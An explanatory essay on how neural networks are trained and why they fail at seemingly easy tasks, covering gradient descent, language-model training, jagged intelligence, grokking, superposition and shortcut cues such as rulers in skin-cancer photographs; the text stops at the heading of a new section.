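# How modern machine learning systems learn, and why they fail at tasks that look easy

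## How these systems are trained, and what makes a task look easy

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Nearly all chatbots, image recognisers and translation programs use a family of machine learning methods called deep learning. A deep learning system is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these numbers slightly, many times over, until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody specifies how the finished system should recognise a dog or finish a sentence, an engineer can understand the training process exactly and still have only a rough idea of what the system learned.

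That is one reason its failures surprise people. The training procedure is well understood, though, and most of it needs only school arithmetic.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

The function is a neural network, named by loose analogy with the brain. Its basic component, a unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and 1, and a bias of −1, the sum is 3 and the unit outputs 3. If the second weight were −1 instead, the sum would be −3 and the unit would output 0.

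Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* compares the layers to the floors of a tall building, where the pixels of a dog photograph go in at the bottom and the dog's breed comes out at the top.

Without the non-linear step, extra layers would be useless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Take two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and suppose the network should output 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. No single weighted sum can do this, because if each input alone raises the output by 1, both together raise it by 2. Two units and an output layer can do it if one unit computes a + b, the other computes a + b − 1 with negative results replaced by zero, and the output layer subtracts twice the second from the first. With one input on, the output is 1 −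 0 = 1, and with both on, it is 2 − 2 = 0. Large networks do the same kind of thing with vastly more units. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

The values of those parameters come from gradient descent. Training starts from random values and needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. Each step of training then applies one rule to every weight:

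new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 3. For a training example with input 2 and correct output 10, the network outputs 6. If the loss is the squared error, it is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so raising the weight will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8, the output rises to 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step brings the weight to 4.28 and the loss to about 2.1, and further steps bring the weight closer to 5, where the loss is zero. If the learning rate is too high, a step can overshoot and increase the loss. At 0.3, the first step would have moved the weight to 7.8 and raised the loss to about 31.

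Computing the gradients for billions of weights efficiently is hard. Back-propagation does this by working backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and reusing the results from each layer for the one beneath it. The training program computes the loss on a small random batch of examples, updates every weight, and moves on to the next batch.

The update rule depends on the loss, not on what the designers wanted. Two settings of the parameters can fit the training data equally well while only one captures the intended task, and the difference may show up only on new inputs. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and test the network on it. The network's performance on such unseen inputs is called its generalisation.

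### From predicting text to answering questions

Large language models learn this way from text. Since a network works on numbers, a program first splits the text into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers that training also adjusts. The network then predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

The Yale Review gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model will put a high probability on "deserved" or "expected" and a very low one on "apocalypse". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word is "deserved" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69. The right answers are already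 in the text, so nobody needs to label anything, and developers can train on as much writing as they can collect.

Most language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. At each position in the text, attention scores the earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends in information from those positions in those proportions. This lets the network connect "he" with the professor or the student several words back.

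The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting system continues text, and is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on demonstrations of good answers, and they pay workers to pick the best of several responses, then use those preferences to update the model further. They also use reinforcement learning, in which, as The Indian Express describes it, the model works through thousands of mathematics problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the model's input.

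A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. This helps because every token gets one pass through the same stack of layers, so an immediate answer allows little computation. Written steps add more passes, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. A reasoning model is a language model whose post-training has taught it to produce a long chain of thought by default. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Typically, a separate network turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers, which the language model then processes alongside the tokens of the question.

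### Easy for people

When people are baffled that such a system fails an "easy" task, they mean a task that is easy for people, which may still require a lot of computation. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers takes a person several minutes with a pencil and a computer chip far less than a millionth of a second. A person can tell a cup from a bowl with no noticeable effort, yet a photograph of a cup consists of millions of numbers, and most of them change when someone turns the cup or switches on a lamp.

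In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. Others in the field, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, said similar things in the 1980s, and the observation is now called Moravec's paradox. Brooks later said that early researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated scientists found challenging, such as chess or proving theorems, which left out abilities like walking across a room.

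Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the machinery behind them is intricate, efficient and mostly unconscious. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. So the skills that feel effortless should be the hardest to reverse-engineer, and those that feel like work may not be intrinsically difficult.

This hypothesis is attractive, but it is hard to test and some cases fit it poorly. For example, recognising faces and recognising voices are ancient skills, yet machines have become good at both. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which problems will turn out easy or hard. If he is right, part of the pattern is a selection effect. Few researchers write about tasks that are trivial for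 both people and machines, or tasks that neither can do, so the tasks they discuss are mostly those that are easy for one and hard for the other.

In 1988, Moravec was thinking of engineers who would have to work out how a skill operates before they could build it. Gradient descent removes that requirement but needs examples, so it matters which skills the data record. The Indian Express points out that the internet holds a good deal about what people do in the digital world and comparatively little about what happens in the physical one. This explanation competes with the evolutionary one, but the two are hard to separate. Minsky observed that people are least aware of what their minds do best. People seldom write down what they are unaware of doing, so text probably describes the old, effortless skills worst.

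Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking, which would leave the car behind. The car has to be at the shop to be repaired, but hardly anyone would bother to write that down. This was one person's informal trial of something close to a trick question, some months after the mathematics olympiad of summer 2025, and the newspaper does not identify the models. The example illustrates this kind of failure but does not show how common it was.

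*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys more systematic evidence, including results from the false-belief test, a standard tool of child psychology. In the test, someone moves a toy while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. GPT-4, released in 2023, struggled with tasks of this sort. Newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard versions, but small changes to the story could still cause errors. The paper plausibly relates several such weaknesses to the next-token objective, to attention that spreads too thinly on complex tasks, and to the lack of any experience outside text. The models it names for the false-belief work all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't establish how the systems of late 2026 would do.

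### Jagged intelligence

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google, credits the phrase "jagged frontier" to work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and by Andrej Karpathy in 2024. The frontier is the boundary between what a model can and cannot do. It is jagged because models can do tasks of great technical complexity but fail at some that seem trivial.

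Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, gave the idea its other common name, "jagged intelligence", in a social media post. He wrote that "some things work extremely well (by human standards)" while others "fail catastrophically", and that it is not always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with human development, in which knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

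People rely on this correlation in everyday life, usually without noticing. An examination for lawyers samples a small part of what a lawyer does, and it is informative because a person who passes can almost certainly also read a letter or count the people in a room, so nobody tests for those abilities. When abilities are not correlated as they are in humans, a high score on the hard part is no longer good evidence of the rest. The Yale Review makes a related complaint that human tests given to language models assume, for instance, that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet.

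Karpathy's phrase "by human standards" also matters, because jaggedness is relative to the order in which people find things difficult. A mathematics professor's abilities would look very uneven if they were measured against a pocket calculator's.

By November 2026 the contrast had become extreme. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

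Alpöge had worked with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. According to International Business Times, in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The computer checks settle whether the proof is right, but the evidence for who contributed what is mainly the word of Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Even allowing generously for this, the result is first-rate research mathematics.

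The Google report, which appeared four days after the proof, provides the other side of the contrast. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models a set of elementary questions, some in text and some with images, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. That figure depends on how many of the questions involved images, and the researchers chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising. Still, they also found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that frontier models had made significant progress on the test over the previous six months. Simple failures in text seem to be getting rarer, but those in images are more persistent. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) had reported that even the best systems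 were far behind ordinary people on a test that forces a model to return to the picture repeatedly.

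## How training builds internal features

Researchers who examine trained networks regularly find features, which are properties of the input that the network encodes and uses, such as fur, edges or grammatical subjects. No programmer put these features there, and the update rule of gradient descent has no term for them. To see how they can arise, it helps to begin with a network simple enough that a person can work out its whole training by hand.

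### Strong patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear step. Such a network cannot compute anything that one layer couldn't, but the second layer does change how it learns. The training equations also have an exact solution.

In an example close to one in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), a network receives the name of a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose and has to output the item's properties. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra, splits the table of items and properties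 into patterns of different strengths, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. The strongest, at about 2.65, covers what all four items have in common. The next, at about 1.73, separates animals from plants. Two weaker ones, both of strength 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The table doesn't label any item as an animal, but the decomposition still separates animals from plants because each pair shares a property that the other pair lacks.

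A pattern can reach the output only by passing through both layers. The strength a with which the network reproduces it is therefore a product of two weights, one from each layer, and the gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. When both weights are close to zero, both gradients are close to zero as well, and almost nothing happens. If the two weights start out equal, a pattern whose strength in the data is s grows according to

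da/dt = (2/τ) × a × (s − a)

where τ is a unit of time, equal to one divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow at the start because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. In between it is fast.

If a starts at 0.01, it reaches half of s after (τ/2s) × ln((s − 0.01)/0.01). For a pattern of strength 4, this is τ/8 × ln 399, or about 0.75τ. For a pattern of strength 1, it is τ/2 × ln 99, or about 2.30τ. When the network has learned half of the strong pattern, it has learned only about 4% of the weak one. It also learns the strong pattern fairly abruptly, going from less than a tenth of the pattern's final size before 0.47τ to more than nine tenths by 1.02τ.

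A network with a single layer of weights shows none of this behavior. When its weights start at zero, every pattern reaches half its final strength at about 0.69τ, whether s is 4 or 1, so the ordering comes from having two layers.

When trained on the table of living things, the network first learns what the items have in common, then the difference between animals and plants, and only later that canaries fly and salmon swim. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and the 2018 paper was about this resemblance. Midway through training, when the network has learned only the two strongest patterns, it treats the canary and the salmon as interchangeable, so its output for "can fly" is 0.5 for both. This error is a by-product of learning something true about animals. Saxe and colleagues found such temporary illusions throughout the periods between jumps in learning, and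 compared them to the false beliefs that young children hold with great confidence.

"Strength" here means only how strongly items and properties are associated in the training data. If an accidental cue is more strongly associated with the right answer than the intended property is, this network will learn the cue first. This is one source of the shortcuts the next section covers.

The exact solution needs small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs and a squared-error loss. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues trained a network with a non-linear step on 32 items with tree-like relationships. The network followed the predicted curves reasonably well, but they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

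### Keeping features and changing them

Non-linear networks can learn in two different ways, and the size of the random starting weights strongly affects which one happens. If the weights start out large, the network can fit the data by changing many weights by a tiny fraction each. The units keep responding to roughly what they responded to by chance at the start, and training only finds a good way to add up these random responses. Theorists call this lazy learning, or the kernel regime. If the weights start out small, the random responses are too weak to be useful, and the loss can't fall much until the units change what they respond to. Theorists call this rich learning.

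Lazy networks can be accurate, but studying them doesn't explain how features form. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) examines two-layer networks whose weights start small. At the start of training, every hidden unit is dormant, meaning that its output is too small to affect the loss noticeably. A dormant unit still has a gradient, and because its weights are tiny, the gradient changes their proportions much faster than their overall size. The unit therefore first comes to respond to whatever best matches the network's remaining errors, and then its weights grow.

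When the first dormant unit becomes large enough to matter, it joins the active units and the loss drops sharply. The active units then adjust together until they cannot lower the loss further. This changes the remaining errors, so the dormant units turn towards a different feature, and the cycle repeats. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with a new feature learned at each drop. In the linear network, this procedure picks out patterns in order of strength, much as Saxe's group had found.

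It is less clear how widely the account applies. Kunin and colleagues proved that it matches gradient descent in one simplified design, in which each input has its own separate pair of weights, as the starting weights shrink to zero. For other networks, it agrees well with simulations, but there is no general proof, and no results cover deep networks. They also acknowledge that real loss curves do not always have visible steps. Perhaps a large model learns so many features that the small steps blur into a smooth curve. That is a reasonable guess, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a smooth curve would then support it as much as a stepped one.

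Another approach studies where training ends rather than the path it takes. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) starts from weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that is added to the loss and pulls every weight towards zero. When training converges, this pull and the pull from the data must cancel.

We can check the theorem on the one-weight network from the previous section, where the input was 2, the correct output was 10, and training was moving the weight toward 5. Suppose we add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weight, with λ = 2, which is far larger than anyone would use but keeps the numbers round. The weight now converges to 4, where the output is 8. According to the theorem, the squared weight must equal −1/λ times the input times the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. That gradient is 2 × (8 − 10) × 4 = −16,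 so the formula gives −½ × 2 × (−16) = 16, which is 4².

For a layer with a whole matrix of weights W and n training examples, the same statement reads

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) × Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the input to the layer on example i and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. The left side records which combinations of its inputs the layer amplifies. The right side is a sum over the training set of what was active and how the loss would respond if it changed. A finished layer therefore amplifies what mattered to the loss, and its weights contain nothing that did not come from the examples.

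The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe it as a straightforward modification of the condition that the gradient is zero. The theorem holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, provided that training uses weight decay and has converged. If developers stop training a large model while its loss is still falling, the theorem does not strictly apply. It also doesn't determine which point training converges to when there are several. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the two sides of the equation were highly correlated by the end of training, generally more so than with an earlier rule called the Neural Feature Ansatz, which had fitted the data though no one knew why.

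### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Theories like these explain how features arise, but they seldom show what a particular network has learned. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an almost complete account of what a network learned for one small task.

The task was clock arithmetic. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 plus 5 is 3. The clock in this experiment had 113 hours, so 100 plus 50 was 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda's group trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order.

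Accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the test sums stayed low. The network had memorised the training answers. The researchers kept training it, and after around 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

To find out what had changed, Nanda's group took the network apart. It had placed the numbers on a circle. Its first step converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Each number thus becomes an angle, and counting up to 113 leads back to the starting point. The middle of the network combines the two numbers according to identities from school trigonometry:

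cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network adds the numbers by adding their angles. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the sum automatically wraps around at 113. The last step gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

A single value of k would barely separate the correct answer from the runner-up. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is too high by 8 scores about 1.40, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

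The best evidence that the network uses this method, rather than something messier, comes from removing parts. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies. They also replaced the network's final scores with the ones their formula predicted, and the loss on the test sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula left out was mostly noise.

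Because the researchers knew the method, they could track it through training. They calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, and again with those five removed. Both measures changed smoothly, well before the test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training sums, then developed the circular method alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped last, as weight decay removed the memorised part. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, describes the memorised part as noise that drowns out the general method on unfamiliar sums. In a sense, the network could therefore do those sums for some time before its test accuracy rose.

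*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that the two mechanisms compete for a limited amount of weight, and that the general method wins because it uses weight more efficiently. A memorised table needs extra weight for each of its 3,830 entries, whereas the circular method handles them all at once, so it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, which weight decay favours. Consistent with this, Nanda's group found that their networks did not grok without some pressure towards smaller weights, though other researchers have argued that quirks of the optimisation procedure can sometimes supply that pressure.

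The staircase theory explains part of this. Kunin and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on a clock with 20 hours, representing the numbers by a mixture of three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the largest wave first and the smallest last. When the inputs are arbitrary symbols, as in the 113-hour experiment, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory doesn't predict which one the network will learn first. Presumably that depends on the random starting weights.

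This is the best-understood case, but it may be too neat, since the task has a perfect answer, the network is tiny, and training continued long after the network had fit the data. But circles also turn up elsewhere. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that had to produce a picture of the answer showed the same delayed jump and used the same identities. (A later section covers how language models add ordinary numbers.) The details are less universal. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that changing the training settings could lead to a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task, and it proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover the variants.

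### More features than dimensions

The decoded network stored the cosine of a sum as a direction, a fixed weighted combination of 512 units, rather than as the output of a single unit. Researchers now assume that most features in most networks take this form. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) calls this a working assumption. The assumption is useful, but it has a surprising consequence for how much a layer can hold.

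The state of a layer with two units is a pair of numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A feature is a direction on the sheet, and the arrow's length along that direction gives the strength of the feature. Two features at right angles do not interfere with each other, but no third direction is at right angles to both. The layer could leave a third feature out, or it could represent all three with directions 120 degrees apart.

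Suppose the next layer measures the arrow along each feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. These match the features' true strengths exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each appears at half its true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their arrows cancel and all three results are zero.

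Whether the three-spoke arrangement is better than dropping a feature depends on how often the features occur. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.00015 with the three-spoke arrangement and 0.01, more than 60 times as large, if the layer drops one feature. If each is present 60% of the time, the error is about 0.86 with the three-spoke arrangement and 0.6 with one feature dropped, so the layer should drop one.

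Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), trained small networks on artificial features and found the same trade-off. When features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and left out the rest. As features became rarer, it represented more of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) maps out a middle ground, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out entirely. The crowding is usually less severe than in the two-dimensional case, because a layer with thousands of units has room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so the disturbance between any two can be slight.

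Masip and colleagues measure how much of a layer is devoted to each feature by dividing the feature's squared overlap with itself by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. Each spoke in the example gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. They also point out that the linear theory of Saxe's group cannot represent superposition. A linear network with two hidden units keeps the two strongest patterns and discards the rest, because it cannot set the unwanted −0.5 to zero.

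If large networks work like this, they will probably struggle with unusual combinations of features. A layer can handle two rare features well separately but garble them when they appear together, which rarely happened in training. This prediction is still tentative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes its chart of when superposition occurs as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer of every model.

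Superposition also makes features hard to find, because a single unit responds to a mixture of them. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to follow features through the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which have 160 million and 410 million parameters. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold during the first 1% of training. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of the remaining training, and well over half of these were present after the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Features that were active across a wide range of text at that point were far more likely to survive to the end than narrow ones (43% against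 0.6% in the smaller model).

This seems to show a real language model learning broad patterns before fine ones, but the evidence is weak. The researchers took one snapshot before training and the next at step 1,000, so they could not see the order of changes in between. Around a third of the lasting features were already faintly active in the random network before training. To test whether the lasting features matter, Stecher's group removed them all and compared the effect with that of removing similar but shorter-lived ones. In the larger model, removing the lasting features raised the loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for the shorter-lived ones, a clear difference. In the smaller model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, and the margins of error overlap.

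### Same picture, different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the view, which it calls representational optimism, that training finds good features by itself if given enough time. It hypothesizes that conventional training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms, for instance by doing arithmetic one way in calculus problems and another way in physics problems. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when the units that change a person's hair colour in a generated image also change the foliage in the background. The paper compares such a representation to spaghetti code, a program that runs but is full of copied fragments and special cases.

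The experiment uses networks that draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel produces the image. This is useful for research because researchers can also plot the response of every unit inside the network as an image.

One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred variations of the networks behind them. Its lineage arrived at a picture of a skull, though nobody was aiming for one. Kumar's group then used gradient descent to train another network to output the same skull. The two pictures match, but the bred network built the image from orderly parts, with close to one mechanism for each aspect of it, whereas the trained network was a jumble inside. When the researchers varied individual weights, the bred networks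 were also much better at changing one underlying concept of the picture at a time.

The demonstration is vivid, and it establishes that networks with very different internals can produce the same perfect output. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more formally that two representations can match on every observation yet differ under intervention. It is unclear how much the demonstration tells us about language models. Kumar's group call their work a position paper and their domain a toy one. They say they are not arguing for Picbreeder as a better method. They use the term "conventional SGD" only for gradient descent on a fixed network with a single fixed target, because they suspect that other uses of gradient descent might do better and that evolutionary methods with a fixed target might do as badly.

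The comparison also seems to favour the bred network, because the skull is an image that network had already drawn neatly, while the trained network had to copy it. A fairer test would include images that neither method had produced. The experiment cannot show the harm to generalisation that the hypothesis predicts, because the picture covers every input the network can receive, leaving no unfamiliar cases on which the trained network's disorder could hurt it. The results on varying individual weights come closest, but they measure how well one can modify the network rather than how well it performs.

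Halfway through training, the clock network contained both a table of memorised answers and a general method for the same sums, and its accuracy on the training data was perfect. That is close to what "fractured" means, but gradient descent then removed the table. Removing it took weight decay, a task with an exact rule and thousands of extra passes through the data. A language model reads most of its text only a few times, so it may never get equivalent training.

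Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is on its way. They propose to call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the mechanics of moving bodies. Researchers know the equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step, but what the equations produce is complex. The paper offers five kinds of evidence that this complexity is manageable. Some cases have exact solutions, such as the linear network at the beginning of this section. Training is simpler to analyse in some limits, such as very wide networks or very small starting weights. Simple empirical laws predict how the loss falls as models grow. Researchers have learned to separate the effects of many training settings, including the learning rate. Different networks often develop similar behaviour and representations.

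This list of partial successes is persuasive. It is also partly a review of the writers' own work, since Kunin and Simon helped develop the staircase theory, and Simon and Boix-Adsera helped develop the convergence theorem. They acknowledge that "our understanding remains primitive" and that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Simon and colleagues want a theory mainly of aggregate quantities, and they expect it to leave out much of the detail. Such a theory could predict a model's loss accurately without establishing whether the model adds numbers by one mechanism or several. Even the finding that different networks develop similar representations would not refute Kumar and colleagues, because networks trained in similar ways could all have similarly disorganized representations. Settling the question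 would require checking whether a large model uses the same mechanism for the same task in different contexts. Kumar and colleagues were able to inspect the skull network's response to every possible input, but they concede that this is intractable for a language model. Researchers can instead choose inputs on which a sound mechanism and an unsound one would give different answers.

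## Cues that stand in for the intended rule

Researchers also use inputs of that kind to detect shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the property the task is about. Gradient descent does not discourage shortcuts, because relying on them also lowers the loss.

### Rulers beside moles

Suppose a network is trained to tell malignant moles from benign ones, using equal numbers of photographs of each. Doctors placed a ruler beside 90% of the malignant moles and 10% of the benign ones. A network that uses only the ruler can reduce its loss from 0.69, the level for guessing, to about 0.33. If the mole's appearance indicates the right diagnosis 80% of the time, a network that uses only the mole can't get below 0.50. A network also tends to learn the stronger association first, as the linear networks studied by Saxe and colleagues did.

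A network that also learns what malignant moles look like will still rely on the ruler. If the two cues are independent given the diagnosis, the network minimizes its loss by multiplying their odds. A ruler counts 9 to 1 for cancer and a benign-looking mole counts 4 to 1 against it, so together they give 9 to 4 for cancer, or 69%. That probability is correct for this collection of photographs. In a clinic where half the moles are again malignant but the staff photograph every mole with a ruler, the ruler carries no information, and the correct probability for a benign-looking mole is 20%. The network still outputs 69% for a benign-looking mole, so it flags every mole in the clinic.

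Testing on held-out photographs would not have exposed the problem. They come from the same collection, with rulers in the same proportions, and the network would get 90% of them right.

Those numbers are invented, but the ruler effect is real. Akhila Narla and colleagues reported in a dermatology journal in 2018 that their skin-cancer classifier had become more likely to call a lesion malignant when a ruler was in the picture, because rulers were more common in their malignant training images. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues ran a more controlled test with the purple ink that surgeons use to mark suspicious moles. They showed a commercial network the same moles with and without the ink, so any difference in the results had to come from the ink. The network correctly classified 84% of the benign moles as benign without the ink, but only 46% with it.

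### Texture, shape and invisible patterns

Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied the same logic to everyday objects in 2019. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the human answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% matched the shape. For ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, the figure was 22%.

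The network had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, in which a patch of fur or skin is often enough to identify the animal. To check that the data were responsible, Geirhos's group repainted the training photographs in random styles, so that texture stopped predicting the label. A network of the same design, trained on the repainted images, followed shape 81% of the time.

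Texture bias has since shrunk considerably. Google researchers reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, followed shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflicted. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found in 2024 that the wording of the request could move a vision-language model's shape preference between 49% and 72%, so the bias in these systems depends partly on what the user seems to be asking for. The original diagnosis is also in some doubt. A conflict test shows which cue has more influence, but the network may still be using the other one. When Tom Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time in 2025, they concluded that the older networks had relied mostly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear, and less on texture.

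Adversarial examples are harder to explain. They are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to see, so that a network gets them wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013, and for several years many researchers attributed them to a defect that happened to make networks sensitive to noise.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the network is responding to real patterns in the data. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is any function that computes a number from the image x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an adversary changes every image, within a small limit, to make f as misleading as possible. A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training rewards only usefulness.

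In one experiment, researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to the next class on the list, then changed its label to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with every dog called a frog. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It got about 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

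The visible shapes could only have misled the new network, since every training image that looked like a dog was labeled "frog". It must have learned from the imperceptible alterations, and the patterns it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs, or it would have done badly on the test. When the researchers picked the new labels at random, which makes the shapes uninformative instead of misleading, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose to 63%. These patterns are like the ruler, except that people can't see them. This account also helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data.

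This explanation doesn't cover every case. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran showed how to construct alterations that fool a network, even though a new network trained on them learns nothing about the classes, so some adversarial examples are just defects.

Adversarial examples have been much harder to fix than texture bias. The main defence is to train on altered images, so that fragile features are no longer useful to the network. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best network classified about 74% of adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, when networks got nearly all the unaltered ones right. Larger models and more data had not solved the problem. People also make some mistakes on such images, as a later section explains.

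### Five small kiwis

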